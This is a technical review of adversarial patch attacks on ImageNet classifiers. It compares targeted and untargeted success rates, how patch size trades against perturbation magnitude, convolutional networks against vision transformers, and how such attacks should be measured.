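| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Ratio of areas |
|---|---|---|---|
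| Croce and colleagues, scattered pixels, VGG | 50 pixels: 97.6% | 150 pixels: 98.2% | 3 |
| Croce and colleagues, white-box square, VGG | 20 by 20: 98.3% | 40 by 40: 99.4% | 4 |
| Croce and colleagues, white-box square, ResNet | 20 by 20: 82.2% | 40 by 40: 94.8% | 4 |
| Yang and colleagues, textured patches | 3% of the image: over 99% | 10% on average: over 99% | 3.3 |

Croce and colleagues chose which sizes to test, so their ratios don't show the minimum area a targeted attack needs. In the white-box tests, four times the area more than made up for the harder goal. In the black-box tests on VGG, success still fell from 87.8% to 72.7%, even though the targeted attack also had five times as many queries.

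Their scattered-pixel attack also allows a comparison at the same limit of 150 pixels on VGG. The untargeted version succeeded on every image, with a median of 25 queries. The targeted version succeeded on 98.2% of images but needed a median of 4,914 queries, nearly 200 times as many. When the pixel limit is generous, much of the added difficulty is therefore in searching for changes that work. A weaker search can make targeted attacks look nearly impossible. The saliency-map method, adapted to ImageNet and given full access to the network, reached the target in only 0.4% of cases with the same 150-pixel limit.

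Results for a single patch size can make the extra cost look larger or smaller than it usually is. *Seeing Isn't Believing* reports both success rates for patches of several sizes on a ResNet:

| Patch | Share of a 224 by 224 image | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 0.1% | 19.3% | 5.5% |
| 16 by 16 | 0.5% | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| 32 by 32 | 2.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 64 by 64 | 8.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

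At 8 by 8, fewer than a third of the patches that changed the label produced the chosen one, compared with 96% at 32 by 32. The true gap between causing any error and forcing a chosen label is probably wider, because the attack optimised every patch for its target, and a patch optimised only to cause an error should cause errors more often.

These patches sat where a saliency method found the strongest response. Position also affects the gap between causing any error and producing the chosen label. On ViT-B/16, 64 by 64 patches in the centre of the image caused an error in 79.9% of cases and produced the chosen label in 53.9%. At the position the saliency method picked, both rates were nearly 100%.

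### Confident patches and universal patches

Many targeted patches also have to meet a confidence threshold or work on many images. Both requirements mean changing more pixels or changing them more, and it is easy to mistake this extra change for an effect of targeting.

The lead needed to reach a 90% threshold ranges from 2.2 logits, if a single rival class has all of the remaining 10%, to 9.1, if the 10% is spread evenly over the other classes. In the worked example, adding even 2.2 to the margin raises the change needed in a 5% region from 82/255 to 104/255, and the minimum area from 1.6% to 2.0%.

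Karmon and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold on their image-specific patches, in the version with unrestricted values. Each attempt had its own random image, target and position. The patch changed the original label in 98% of attempts, made the target the top label in 91%, and gave the target a probability of at least 90% in 79%. The threshold therefore cost more than the choice of label, 12 points against 7. (The paper is inconsistent about the sample. It describes 100 attempts, then gives the 79% as a share of 110, and later counts 75 successes out of 100.)

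Their unrestricted universal patches scored 100%, 89% and 43% on these three criteria. Having to work on new images hardly affected how often the target came top, but it nearly halved the share of confident results. One likely reason is that the image-specific attack could keep adjusting its patch on the image it was tested on, while the universal patches had to work on new images without further adjustment.

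The comparison is rough because the two sets of patches also differed in their targets and positions. Karmon and colleagues give no image-specific results for patches within the valid range, so it isn't clear how much smaller a valid patch can be if it only has to work on one image.

Black-box attacks on VGG by Croce and colleagues suggest that a universal targeted patch needs roughly 1.6 times the area of an image-specific one for a similar success rate. With the same search method, image-specific 40 by 40 patches succeeded in 72.7% of cases and universal 50 by 50 patches in 70.8%. The comparison is rough because the image-specific attack had 50,000 queries per image, the universal attack had 100,000 per patch, and neither came close to the limit for its patch size. The white-box attack reached 99.4% with 40 by 40 patches.

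Brown and colleagues plotted the success of their universal toaster patches against size. For each size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 random test images, and for the main white-box attack they averaged the results over five networks. According to Karmon and colleagues, the curve shows that a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, and that a disguised patch had to cover about 35%. A photograph of a real toaster did much worse at the same sizes, so the patches didn't succeed merely because they looked like toasters.

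The 10% figure comes from a patch that had to produce one chosen label on five networks, on any image, in any position and after rotation or rescaling, so it is only sometimes useful as a rule of thumb. Karmon and colleagues dropped most of these requirements and, with a fifth of the area, made their chosen label rank first in 74.1% of cases. An attacker who disguises the patch has less freedom to choose its colours, which would explain why the disguised version needed more than three times the area of the plain one.

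### Easy and hard targets

The cost also depends on which label the attacker wants. Karmon and colleagues published a table for their universal patches within the valid range, with 14 target classes and about 40 original classes. Baseball was the easiest target and scored above 0.9 for all but four of the original classes. Volcano was the hardest. Its best score was 0.49, on images of a wing, and most of its scores were below 0.2. Monitor was also difficult, with a maximum of 0.57. (The caption describes these numbers as the average probability of the target, while the text calls them success rates.)

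Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture, such as a baseball's stitching, than one that depends on the overall layout of a scene, such as a volcano. They present this as a guess, since 14 classes are too few to test it. Many of the patches, especially those within the valid range, contain recognisable features of the target, such as fur or eyes, which gives the idea some support.

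The original class matters too. Almost every patch failed on images of an academic gown. Even with baseball as the target, the score was only 0.18, and with each of the other 13 targets it was 0.02 or less. Images of a hatchet were nearly as resistant. But the test set had only 100 images, two or three for each original class, so a few unusual photographs could account for these results.

With larger patches, the differences between targets can disappear. Dutta and Zhang attacked a ResNet-50 using image-specific patches that covered 14% of the image, and succeeded 99.6% of the time for iPod, 99.3% for baseball and 99.5% for toaster. In Karmon and colleagues' table, iPod was one of the harder targets, with scores below 0.5 for most original classes. The larger area and the easier, image-specific task probably both contributed to this difference.

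### Do targeted patches need unlimited changes?

Dutta and Zhang argue that "unbounded perturbations are essential" for targeted patches. They point out that earlier researchers who limited how much pixels could change, to make patches invisible, attempted only untargeted attacks. Their own attack, IAP, can change a pixel to any valid value. It looks for a position where the classifier is sensitive and people are unlikely to notice a change. It then changes each pixel's brightness more than its hue and penalises changes that are easy to see.

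Their main experiment contradicts the claim, at least for large patches. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, one from each class, with 84 by 84 patches and "toaster" as the target. One comparison method was masked PGD with a limit of 16/255.

| Network | Masked PGD, at most 16/255 | IAP, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 98.8% | 99.6% |
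| Swin Transformer Base | 70.5% | 99.4% |

On three of the four networks, a change of one sixteenth of the valid range was enough for at least 96.5% of images. On VGG16, the capped attack did better than Karmon and colleagues' uncapped method, which reached 93.6%. The worked example predicted that a change of 29/255 would be needed at this size, so these networks were easier to fool than the imaginary network in that example.

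The results on the larger network, Swin Transformer Base, are the best evidence for the claim. Removing the limit may have helped with the 29% of images on which masked PGD failed. But the two attacks also use different losses and update rules, so the limit might not be the cause. Testing masked PGD with limits of 32/255 and 64/255 on the same network would have shown how much of the gap the limit explains. The attack with the limit was also weaker on ResNet-50 in the paper's face-recognition tests, with 67.1% against 94.5%.

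IAP itself didn't seem to rely on large changes. On all four networks, its patches changed the region less on average, relative to the original's brightness, than the capped patches did. Dutta and Zhang don't report the largest changes, so some individual pixels may still have changed a great deal.

Attacks with no limit on the size of the change often change far more than they need to. When Dutta and Zhang replaced IAP's update rule with Adam on Swin Transformer Base, the success rate rose only from 99.4% to 100%, but structural similarity inside the patch (1 means two images are identical) fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

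A magnitude limit doesn't make a patch hard to see. In a study with 28 participants, people picked out the patched image 94.5% of the time when it came from the capped attack and 4.2% of the time when it came from IAP. The claim that targeted patches need large, carefully placed changes may be easier to defend as advice on hiding patches than as a statement about what it takes to fool a classifier.

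The 14% result doesn't show whether the claim holds for smaller patches. If 16/255 is just enough at 14%, the scaling law implies that the attacker would need about 56/255 at 4% of the image and 113/255 at 2%. Below 0.9%, even the full valid range would not be enough. By this estimate, the claim is wrong for large patches but becomes more accurate as they shrink.

Dutta and Zhang did test IAP at smaller sizes on Swin Transformer Base, again with no magnitude limit:

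| Area | Success rate | Structural similarity inside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.64 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.78 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.85 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.92 |
| 12% | 99.0% | 0.93 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.97 |

As the patch shrank, the attack changed the region more and still succeeded less often. This is some of the most direct evidence that compact, targeted patches on ImageNet follow the trade-off. It doesn't test the scaling law, though, because the success rate varied and structural similarity doesn't measure how much each pixel changed.

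Some of the failures at small sizes may also come from stopping too early, since these runs had at most 1,000 rounds. For patches covering 6% of the image, Dutta and Zhang raised the success rate from 94.2% to 98.6% by allowing 3,500 rounds, and the similarity score fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. A patch covering 2% of the image could therefore probably exceed the 72.2% success rate reported here.

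The published tables include the 16/255 limit only for 84 by 84 patches. The closest evidence for smaller patches comes from Guo and colleagues' tests on driving scenes, where targeted patches covering 1% of the image succeeded about 30% of the time under the same limit. Those tests attacked vision-language models that the attacker couldn't access directly. They show that small targeted patches with small changes can sometimes work, but we can't infer from them how often such patches would work on an ImageNet classifier.

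## How can a small region outweigh the rest of the image?

A small patch can influence a neural network's answer more than everything around it because the network doesn't weight each region of an image by its area. In a convolutional network, the patch can create a few very strong feature values that dominate an average. In a vision transformer, it can become the main source of information for every other part of the image. In both cases, the network's response to each pixel can change as the patch changes, so the change needed may be larger or smaller than the linear estimate.

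### How a patch spreads through a convolutional network

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. Each further layer widens the part of the image that an output depends on, called its receptive field. Along one row of pixels, an output depends on three pixels in the first layer, five in the second and seven in the third. If all the weights are equal, the influence of those seven pixels is in the ratio 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1, so the middle pixel counts seven times as much as the pixel at either end.

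*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases the influence of input pixels on an output follows a bell curve, so only a fraction of the output's full receptive field has a real effect on it. According to *PatchGuard* (2020), the full field of each output in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 is 483 by 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224 by 224 image. A patch can therefore reach every output of that layer in principle, but it mostly affects those nearby.

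For an image of this size, the last layer has a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with its own list of features. The network averages the features over the 49 positions and turns the average into logits. Both steps are linear, so turning each position's features into local logits and then averaging those gives the same result.

A single local logit can be very large. Suppose the banana logit exceeds the toaster logit by 2 on average across the 49 positions. A patch that affects all 49 positions equally has to shift each local difference by 2 to close the gap. If it affects only 12, it has to shift each by 2 × 49/12 ≈ 8.2, and if it affects only one, by 98.

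*PatchGuard* reports that patches covering 3% of the pixels made a ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet images. But the share of positions where the correct class didn't have the highest local logit rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%, an increase of about 12 positions out of 49. The attack also produced extremely large local logits for the wrong class, some above 20, which helps to explain how so few positions could decide the average. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) similarly found that universal patches usually produce feature vectors with very large norms deep in the network.

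A patch's position affects how many of these features it can reach. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, attacked ResNets at every position on a grid and succeeded most often near the centre. The same was true of photographs with the main object in a corner, so the cause isn't just that photographers centre their subjects. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels feed into more of the network's units than pixels near the edge.

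### How a patch captures attention in a transformer

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a token, which is a list of numbers. Papers usually call these squares "patches", even when they contain no adversarial patch. An extra token, the class token, collects the information used to choose the final label. An adversarial patch that fills exactly one square covers 0.5% of the image and at first changes only one token.

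Attention then spreads the change. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then updates each token with the weighted average of all the values, so even the first layer can carry information from one corner of the image to the opposite one.

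Because the softmax is exponential, one token can dominate this average. If 197 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.5%. Raising one token's score by 5.3 gives it half of the weight, and raising it by 9.9 gives it 99%. If its score rises this much for every query, nearly all the information the other tokens receive in that layer comes from the patch.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) used simulated tokens to measure how large a change this takes. The attacker could change each number in one token by up to ε, and had to make at least 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 99% or more. A smaller ε was enough when the query and key weights were larger, when the tokens had more dimensions, and when the average input was further from zero. In the last case, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a single key towards the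 queries makes it the best match for all of them.

Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the query and key weights together can amplify an input by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. For DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size trained differently, the factor is 175. The simulation limits how much a token can change, not how much its pixels can, so it doesn't show how much each pixel must change.

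The gradient at the original image may barely reveal this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues split the gradient into a part that passes through the values and a part that passes through the attention weights. The attention part was typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. In the example with 197 tokens, a token's score must rise by 5.3 for it to get half of the weight, but a linear estimate from the starting point gives 98.

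Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's loss that rewards high attention scores before the softmax. They put a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images. PGD with momentum reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1% with the usual loss and to 0.1% with the extra term. The term made more difference on a ViT-B that takes 384 by 384 images, where the same patch covers 0.17% of the image. Accuracy under attack was 13.2% with the usual loss and 1.9% with the extra term.

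A patch's success also depends on how it lines up with the squares. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small, a smaller transformer, on 61.5% of images when a 16 by 16 pixel patch filled one square exactly, and on 47.9% when they placed it at random. Moving a finished patch by one pixel cut its success rate to 0.3%, while moving it by 16 pixels, onto the next square, cut it to 8.4%. On a ResNet-50, the 16-pixel shift cut it to 0.3%.

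### Is the patch the most salient thing in the image?

Brown and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that patches work by being "much more salient than objects in the real world". A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label in training, so the network has to learn which object stands out. A patch might exploit this by standing out more than anything else in the image.

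Karmon and colleagues tested whether the patch captures all of the network's attention by repairing patched images. They took gradient steps over the whole image until the network returned to the original label, and added up the absolute changes to each pixel. They also tried pushing the image away from the attacker's label instead of towards the original one. If the patch did capture all of the attention, most of the changes should have fallen inside it, but many fell outside, for instance on the body of a whale that the network had labelled a baseball. In two other examples, the changes were mostly outside the patch. However, the researchers show selected images and don't count how often each pattern occurred.

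Dutta and Zhang applied Grad-CAM to patched images. Grad-CAM combines a network's last feature maps into a heat map of the evidence for a class. The hottest point lay outside the patch in about 70% of the images. The share ranged from 53.7% on ResNet-50 to 81.3% on Swin Transformer Base.

The patches covered only 14% of the image, so the hottest point fell inside them about twice as often as a random point would. This makes the result weaker evidence against Brown and colleagues than it looks. Even the comparison with chance is uncertain, because the attack tends to place patches where Grad-CAM already shows strong evidence in the unaltered image. The attack also keeps its patches inconspicuous to people, so they may stand out less to a network than a toaster sticker does.

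These tests measure different things. The repair test finds the pixels that could most easily correct the answer, which need not be the ones that caused the error. In a linear classifier that gives every pixel the same weight, the gradient is the same at every pixel, with or without a patch. If a patch covering 2% of the image changes the label, a repair by gradient steps would put only 2% of the correction inside the patch, although the patch caused the whole error.

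Gu and colleagues measured how much of the gradient falls inside a patch after an attack. On a ResNet-50, a patch with 0.51% of the pixels had 0.42% of the gradient, so it was no more sensitive than the rest of the image. This agrees with Karmon and colleagues' results. On DeiT-small, a transformer, a patch of the same size had 1.98% of the gradient, about four times its proportional share. Tracing attention through the layers also showed that the transformer's attention shifted towards the patch.

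Grad-CAM is closer to what Brown and colleagues meant, because it maps evidence for a class. But the location of the hottest point on the map doesn't show how much evidence a region supplies in total. A large patch can supply more evidence than any object by adding moderate amounts at many positions, even if the hottest point lies elsewhere.

The local logits in *PatchGuard* are probably the best test of the salience claim for convolutional networks, and they support it because the patches produced unusually strong evidence for the wrong class. The gradient results don't contradict this, but they suggest that a method for finding patches shouldn't assume the gradient is largest inside them.

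### Convolutional networks against transformers

Early comparisons of the two designs often did not separate the effects of architecture and training. Gu and colleagues avoided this by training ResNets with the same recipe as DeiT transformers of similar size. With one 16 by 16 pixel patch, they fooled the ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images and DeiT-small on 61.5%. With two patches, the rates were 59.3% and 95.4%. Targeted attacks with one patch also succeeded more often on the transformer, at 24.9% compared with 7.4% on the ResNet.

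Unlike adversarial patches, ordinary damage hurt the ResNet-50 more than the transformer, DeiT-small. When Gu and colleagues applied noise, blur and similar corruptions to 96 of the 196 squares, the ResNet-50 failed on 18.2% of images and DeiT-small on 7.4%. A transformer can use attention to give little weight to damaged squares, but an attacker can exploit the same mechanism to make it give far too much weight to one square.

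Results from two other designs suggest that attention is the cause. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same kind of squares but has no attention, and a single patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled the ResNet-50. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, were also about as robust as convolutional networks. That advantage doesn't hold for larger patches. Dutta and Zhang's patches, which covered 14% of the image, succeeded more than 99% of the time on two Swin networks.

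Lovisotto and colleagues found an even larger gap: under their strongest attacks, accuracy was 49.0% for a ResNet-50 and 0.1% for ViT-B. But they put the patch in a corner, where convolutional networks are least vulnerable, and the two networks had different training.

The ranking reverses when the attacker makes the patch for a different network. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten published patches that other researchers had computed on three older convolutional networks. The patches reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 85.1% to 82.7%. These patches were never optimised to attract a transformer's attention, so a transformer that resists them can still be easy to fool with a patch made for it.

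Kumar and Agarwal also added random noise to the patched images. One kind of noise raised the patches' success rate from 7.0% to 30.3% on the ResNet-50 and from 0.7% to 5.7% on ViT-B/16. The noise may have reduced the margin the patch had to overcome.

Results also vary widely among transformers. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) attacked four versions of ViT-B/16, with success rates from 40.04% to 99.97%. The most resistant version was trained on more labelled images than the version that was fooled 66.40% of the time. The paper presents these results as evidence that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but the researchers seem to have optimised a separate patch for each transformer.

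These figures also aren't comparable with the ImageNet results. The networks only had to decide whether an image showed a person, and the attack succeeded if they missed one. The researchers cropped each image around its main object and covered 30% to 60% of the cropped image with a patch, which could have hidden much of the person. Without a test using random noise or a plain square, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the adversarial pattern.

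A filtering step can make transformers more resistant to patches. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) added one and retained 46.3% accuracy against four patches, each covering 1% of the image.

### What happens as the changes grow

A network can respond more strongly or more weakly as a patch's pixel values move further from the originals. Many convolutional networks contain units that output zero for any negative input. A unit that starts at zero contributes nothing to the gradient, but a large change can switch it on and make it respond strongly. Once a patch has switched a unit off, pushing the unit's input further below zero has no effect. In attention, a token's weight can similarly rise very quickly, but it can't exceed 1.

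Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, provide the best data on this. They attacked 2,500 ImageNet images by changing between one and four squares of 16 by 16 pixels, with several limits on the change to each colour value. On transformers, they chose the squares that received the most attention, and on ResNets those with the largest gradients. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly:

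| Largest change allowed | ResNet-50, one square | DeiT-S, one square | ResNet-50, four squares | DeiT-S, four squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.2% | 66.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 43.7% | 60.6% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 32/255 | 35.2% | 45.8% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 64/255 | 29.2% | 30.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 128/255 | 24.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| No limit | 24.0% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When the attack alters one square, the ResNet-50 is more vulnerable to small changes and DeiT-S to large ones. Raising the limit on each pixel's change from 64/255 to 128/255 lowered DeiT-S's accuracy by 16.3 percentage points and the ResNet-50's by only 4.6. This fits the idea that a token needs a fairly large change before it can capture attention.

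Gu and colleagues found a different ranking for small changes. When they limited the change to each pixel to 8/255, they fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and a ResNet-18 on 2.9%. The two studies used models trained with different recipes. Gu and colleagues also averaged over all patch positions, while Fu and colleagues chose the most sensitive ones. Either difference could explain the conflict.

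The table also allows a rough test of the scaling law, which predicts that one square needs four times the magnitude of four squares to have the same effect. Four squares at 8/255 reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 15.0%. One square reduced it only to 35.2% at the predicted 32/255, and to 24.0% with no limit on magnitude. On DeiT-S, four squares at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 28.3%, and one square needed slightly more than 64/255 to match that, about twice the predicted magnitude.

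For these small squares, the linear account underestimates the change needed, and on the ResNet-50 no valid change was large enough. Keeping pixels within the valid range explains only a little of the shortfall. If the original colours are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this limit reduces the average change at 32/255 by about 6%. The networks probably responded less than proportionally to large changes, which would also help to explain why the large, faint patches of Fendley and colleagues did better than small opaque ones. However, the four squares could lie apart and affect different parts of the network, so they aren't equivalent to one patch of four times the area.

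Fu and colleagues changed 0.5% of each image's pixels and compared confining the changes to one square with allowing them anywhere. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, was 24.0% when the changes were confined to a square and 0.2% when they could be anywhere. For DeiT-S, a transformer, it was 7.9% and 3.6%. Confining the changes therefore protected the convolutional network much more than the transformer, probably because attention can carry a change in one square to the whole image.

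## How should patch attacks be measured on ImageNet?

A patch attack's success rate depends on how researchers run and score the attack, as well as on the network. The same patches on the same network can succeed in 46% of cases by one common definition of success and 2% by another. To compare two studies, a reader needs to know which images the researchers counted, what they counted as a success, the attacker's target label, the patch's size and position, the limit on each pixel's change, the number of steps and restarts, and the input resolution.

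### One attack, five scores

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made patches and tested them on 127 networks. Their results for a ResNet-18 are enough to compute five scores. The network labelled 69.7% of the test images correctly without a patch and 28.9% with one. The patch's target class scored highest in 43.1% of cases and was in the top five in 73.9%.

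A study that counts every wrong answer, as *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* does, would report a success rate of 100 − 28.9 = 71.1%. That includes images the network got wrong before anyone added a patch. The loss of accuracy is 69.7 − 28.9 = 40.8 percentage points. Dividing this by the original accuracy gives 40.8/69.7 = 58.5%, the share of right answers lost. This last score is closest to the success rate that Shirian and colleagues use, because they attack only images that the network classifies correctly. (The two can differ slightly, since a patch occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

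| Network | Wrong answers with a patch | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of right answers lost | Target comes top | Target in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.1% | 40.8 | 58.5% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.1% | 22.8 | 32.7% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | 45.9% | 19.6 | 26.6% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 61.5% | 15.0 | 28.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The definition of a successful attack can change which network looks safer. Under attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 gives more wrong answers than GoogLeNet, but only because it already misclassifies 46.5% of the unaltered images. It loses a smaller share of its right answers and picks the attacker's class only 0.3% of the time. Some of that 0.3% isn't due to the patches, since a network that ignored them would still pick any given class for about 0.1% of images on average.

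A confidence threshold changes the score again. It cost the image-specific patches of Karmon and colleagues 12 points.

A patch size in pixels means little without the input resolution. Researchers working on certified defences, which can prove that no patch of a given size changes an answer, usually state the percentage of the image covered instead. *CertMask* (2025), for example, uses squares that cover 1%, 2% and 3% of an ImageNet image. On a 224 by 224 image, those are about 22, 32 and 39 pixels wide.

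The number of images limits how small a difference a study can detect. A measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 images and 3 points with 1,000.

### How ImageNet-Patch works

Computing new patches for every network is slow, so Pintor and colleagues computed ten patches once and released them for anyone to paste onto images. Each is 50 by 50 pixels and targets a different class: soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock or cellular phone.

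ImageNet-Patch optimised each patch on three networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, using 20 training images, each from a different class and none from the target class. In each round, the algorithm pastes the patch onto all 20 images, with a new random rotation and shift each time. It computes the cross-entropy loss for the target class on each network, averages the resulting 60 gradients and takes one step to lower the loss. Over 5,000 rounds, one patch therefore takes 300,000 gradient computations. Averaging the gradients favours patterns that work on all three networks and on many photographs.

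The rotations go up to 22.5 degrees either way, and the shifts up to 68 pixels from the centre of the image in each direction. The patch size is fixed, so an unrotated patch is always at least 19 pixels from the edge. Keeping patches away from the edge probably raises the success rate on convolutional networks, since Gu and colleagues found that patches fooled ResNets most often near the centre.

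To test the patches, Pintor and colleagues pasted each one onto the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images, again with random rotations and shifts, which gave 50,000 patched images. A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the same share for the patched images. The success rate is the share of patched images that the network gives the patch's target label.

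The patches forced their target label most often on the three networks used to make them, in 25.6% to 61.0% of cases, and robust accuracy there was 9.4% to 28.9%. On three other ordinarily trained networks, they forced the target label in 1.7% to 10.6% of cases, and robust accuracy was 41.2% to 54.1%. On three adversarially trained networks, they forced it in at most 0.5% of cases, and robust accuracy was 38.5% to 49.5%. The most robust network in the detailed results was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%.

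Any patch hides part of the picture and adds unfamiliar edges, so it would cause some errors even without an adversarial pattern. Pintor and colleagues therefore also tested all 127 networks with random patches. If a random patch lowers a network's accuracy from 70% to 65% and an optimised one lowers it to 47%, the pattern accounts for only 18 of the 23 points lost.

With random patches, a network's accuracy was close to a linear function of its clean accuracy. The fit was looser with optimised patches, partly because adversarially trained networks did better than their clean accuracy would predict. Resistance to adversarial patches therefore doesn't depend only on general accuracy. The paper shows the random-patch results only as plots, so readers can't calculate exactly how much the pattern contributed for each network.

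The journal version of *ImageNet-Patch* (2023) also tested printed patches, using 90 photographs of them with a joystick, a sandal and a lemon. Targeted success on the three source networks was lower than in the digital test, falling from 43.1% to 23.3% on ResNet-18, for example. The paper describes the printed patches as less effective than the digital ones, but Inception v3 lost 82% of its right answers in the photographs, compared with 41% in the digital test. Without photographs of a random printed patch, we can't tell how many of these errors came from the pattern and how many from putting a sticker next to or over a small object.

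### Why transferred patches give only a lower bound

The ten patches measure how well a network resists an attacker who has never had access to it. The test needs only one run of the network per image and no gradients. Because every network is tested on the same patches, the results don't depend on how carefully each researcher tuned an attack.

An attacker with access to the network can do at least as well as the ten ready-made patches by picking the most effective one for each image, and can usually do better by optimising a new patch. If the ready-made patches make a network misclassify 30% of the images it otherwise gets right, patches of that size can make it misclassify at least 30%. We can infer very little from a result of 3% about how vulnerable the network is to patches made for it.

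This matters most for transformers. In Kumar and Agarwal's 2026 test, the ten patches made ViT-B/16 lose only 2.8% of its right answers, and Swin-Tiny, a small Swin transformer, lose 2.4%. Yet the white-box patches of Lovisotto and colleagues, which covered a tenth of the area, fooled a ViT-B almost every time. Those patches had an easier task, because each was made for a specific image and a fixed position. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) computes patches on the transformers themselves that work at random positions. From the smallest of three sizes to the largest, their success rate rose from 6.7% to 97.1% on ViT-B/16 and from 59.5% to 99.6% on a Swin transformer. ViT-B/16's apparent resistance to the ten patches therefore probably has more to do with where the patches came from than with the network.

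In rankings based on transferred patches, too, a network may do well because it resists patches in general, or because it has little in common with AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, the networks used to make the patches. Pintor and colleagues call their evaluation approximate for this reason, and note that it covers only ten targets and one attack method. Random placement also understates the danger. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, the plate patch did more than twice as well at the best position in each image.

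Results on these patches aren't always comparable with each other either. Kumar and Agarwal used a 100-class version of ImageNet, on which the ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 76.1% instead of 69.7%. The newest designs in their test, ViT and Swin, date from 2020 and 2021. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) uses the name ImageNet-Patch for a test with 400 images, half of them patched, and with patches from 25 by 25 to 65 by 65 pixels. It reports accuracy over all 400 images, so a network that gets 80% of the clean images and 20% of the patched ones right would score 50%.

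Certified defences give an upper bound on how often patch attacks can succeed. If a defence guarantees that 60% of images keep their correct label under any patch covering 2% of the image, then attacks of that size can cause errors on at most 40%. The highest possible success rate lies between that of the best known attack and this bound.

### Errors that distort the trade-off

Technical mistakes affect some patch sizes more than others. Small patches need the largest changes per pixel, so an attack that fails to make large changes makes small patches look weaker than they are.

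A step size that is too small can make small patches appear to fail. Godfrey and colleagues found that PGD with some standard step sizes never reached its magnitude limit. Suppose the steps add up to at most 0.1, and a large patch needs a change of 0.05 to fool the classifier while a small one needs 0.2. The small patch will then fail at every limit, although with larger steps it would succeed at a limit of 0.2.

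Godfrey and colleagues chose their step size by treating the attack as a random walk. After T random steps of size η, the value that has moved furthest out of d values has moved by about zη√T. The factor z grows slowly with d, and is 4.36 for all the colour values of a 224 by 224 image. Setting this distance equal to the limit ε, and doubling the step to be safe, gives

η = 2ε / (z√T)

With 16 steps, η is 0.115ε, so a value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit in nine steps. For a set of 1% of the colour values, z is about 3.2 and the step is larger, at 0.156ε.

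This rule makes it likely that the largest change reaches the limit, but a value whose gradient keeps changing sign may move much less. The printed algorithm also scales down the whole perturbation whenever its largest value exceeds ε, instead of reducing only the values that are too large. A study of the trade-off should therefore report both the limit and how far the colour values typically moved.

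Clipping a finished perturbation to a smaller limit is another mistake. In the CIFAR-10 control by Shirian and colleagues, clipping afterward lowered measured success by up to 88 points compared with enforcing the limit during the attack. The earlier linear classifier, with weights of 3 and −4 and a margin of 2, shows why. An L1 attack changes only the second value, raising it by 0.5. Clipping that change to 0.3 lowers the margin by only 1.2, so the attack fails. Lowering the first value by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 would reduce the margin by 2.1, so that attack would succeed within the same limit.

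Clipping probably weakens patch attacks less than L1 attacks, relative to rerunning the attack at the tighter limit. An L1 attack concentrates its changes on a few values, while a patch attack without a magnitude limit usually changes every value in the region. In a linear classifier, clipping such a patch would work as well as rerunning the attack, because every change would still have the right direction. In a real network, the best colours under a tight limit can differ from those under a loose one, so the attack still has to run separately for each limit.

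Allowing pixel values outside the valid range inflates the attack's success rate, as it did for Karmon and colleagues' universal patches. The inflation should be greatest for small patches, whose pixels reach the edge of the valid range first, so this error can completely hide the minimum area a patch needs to succeed.

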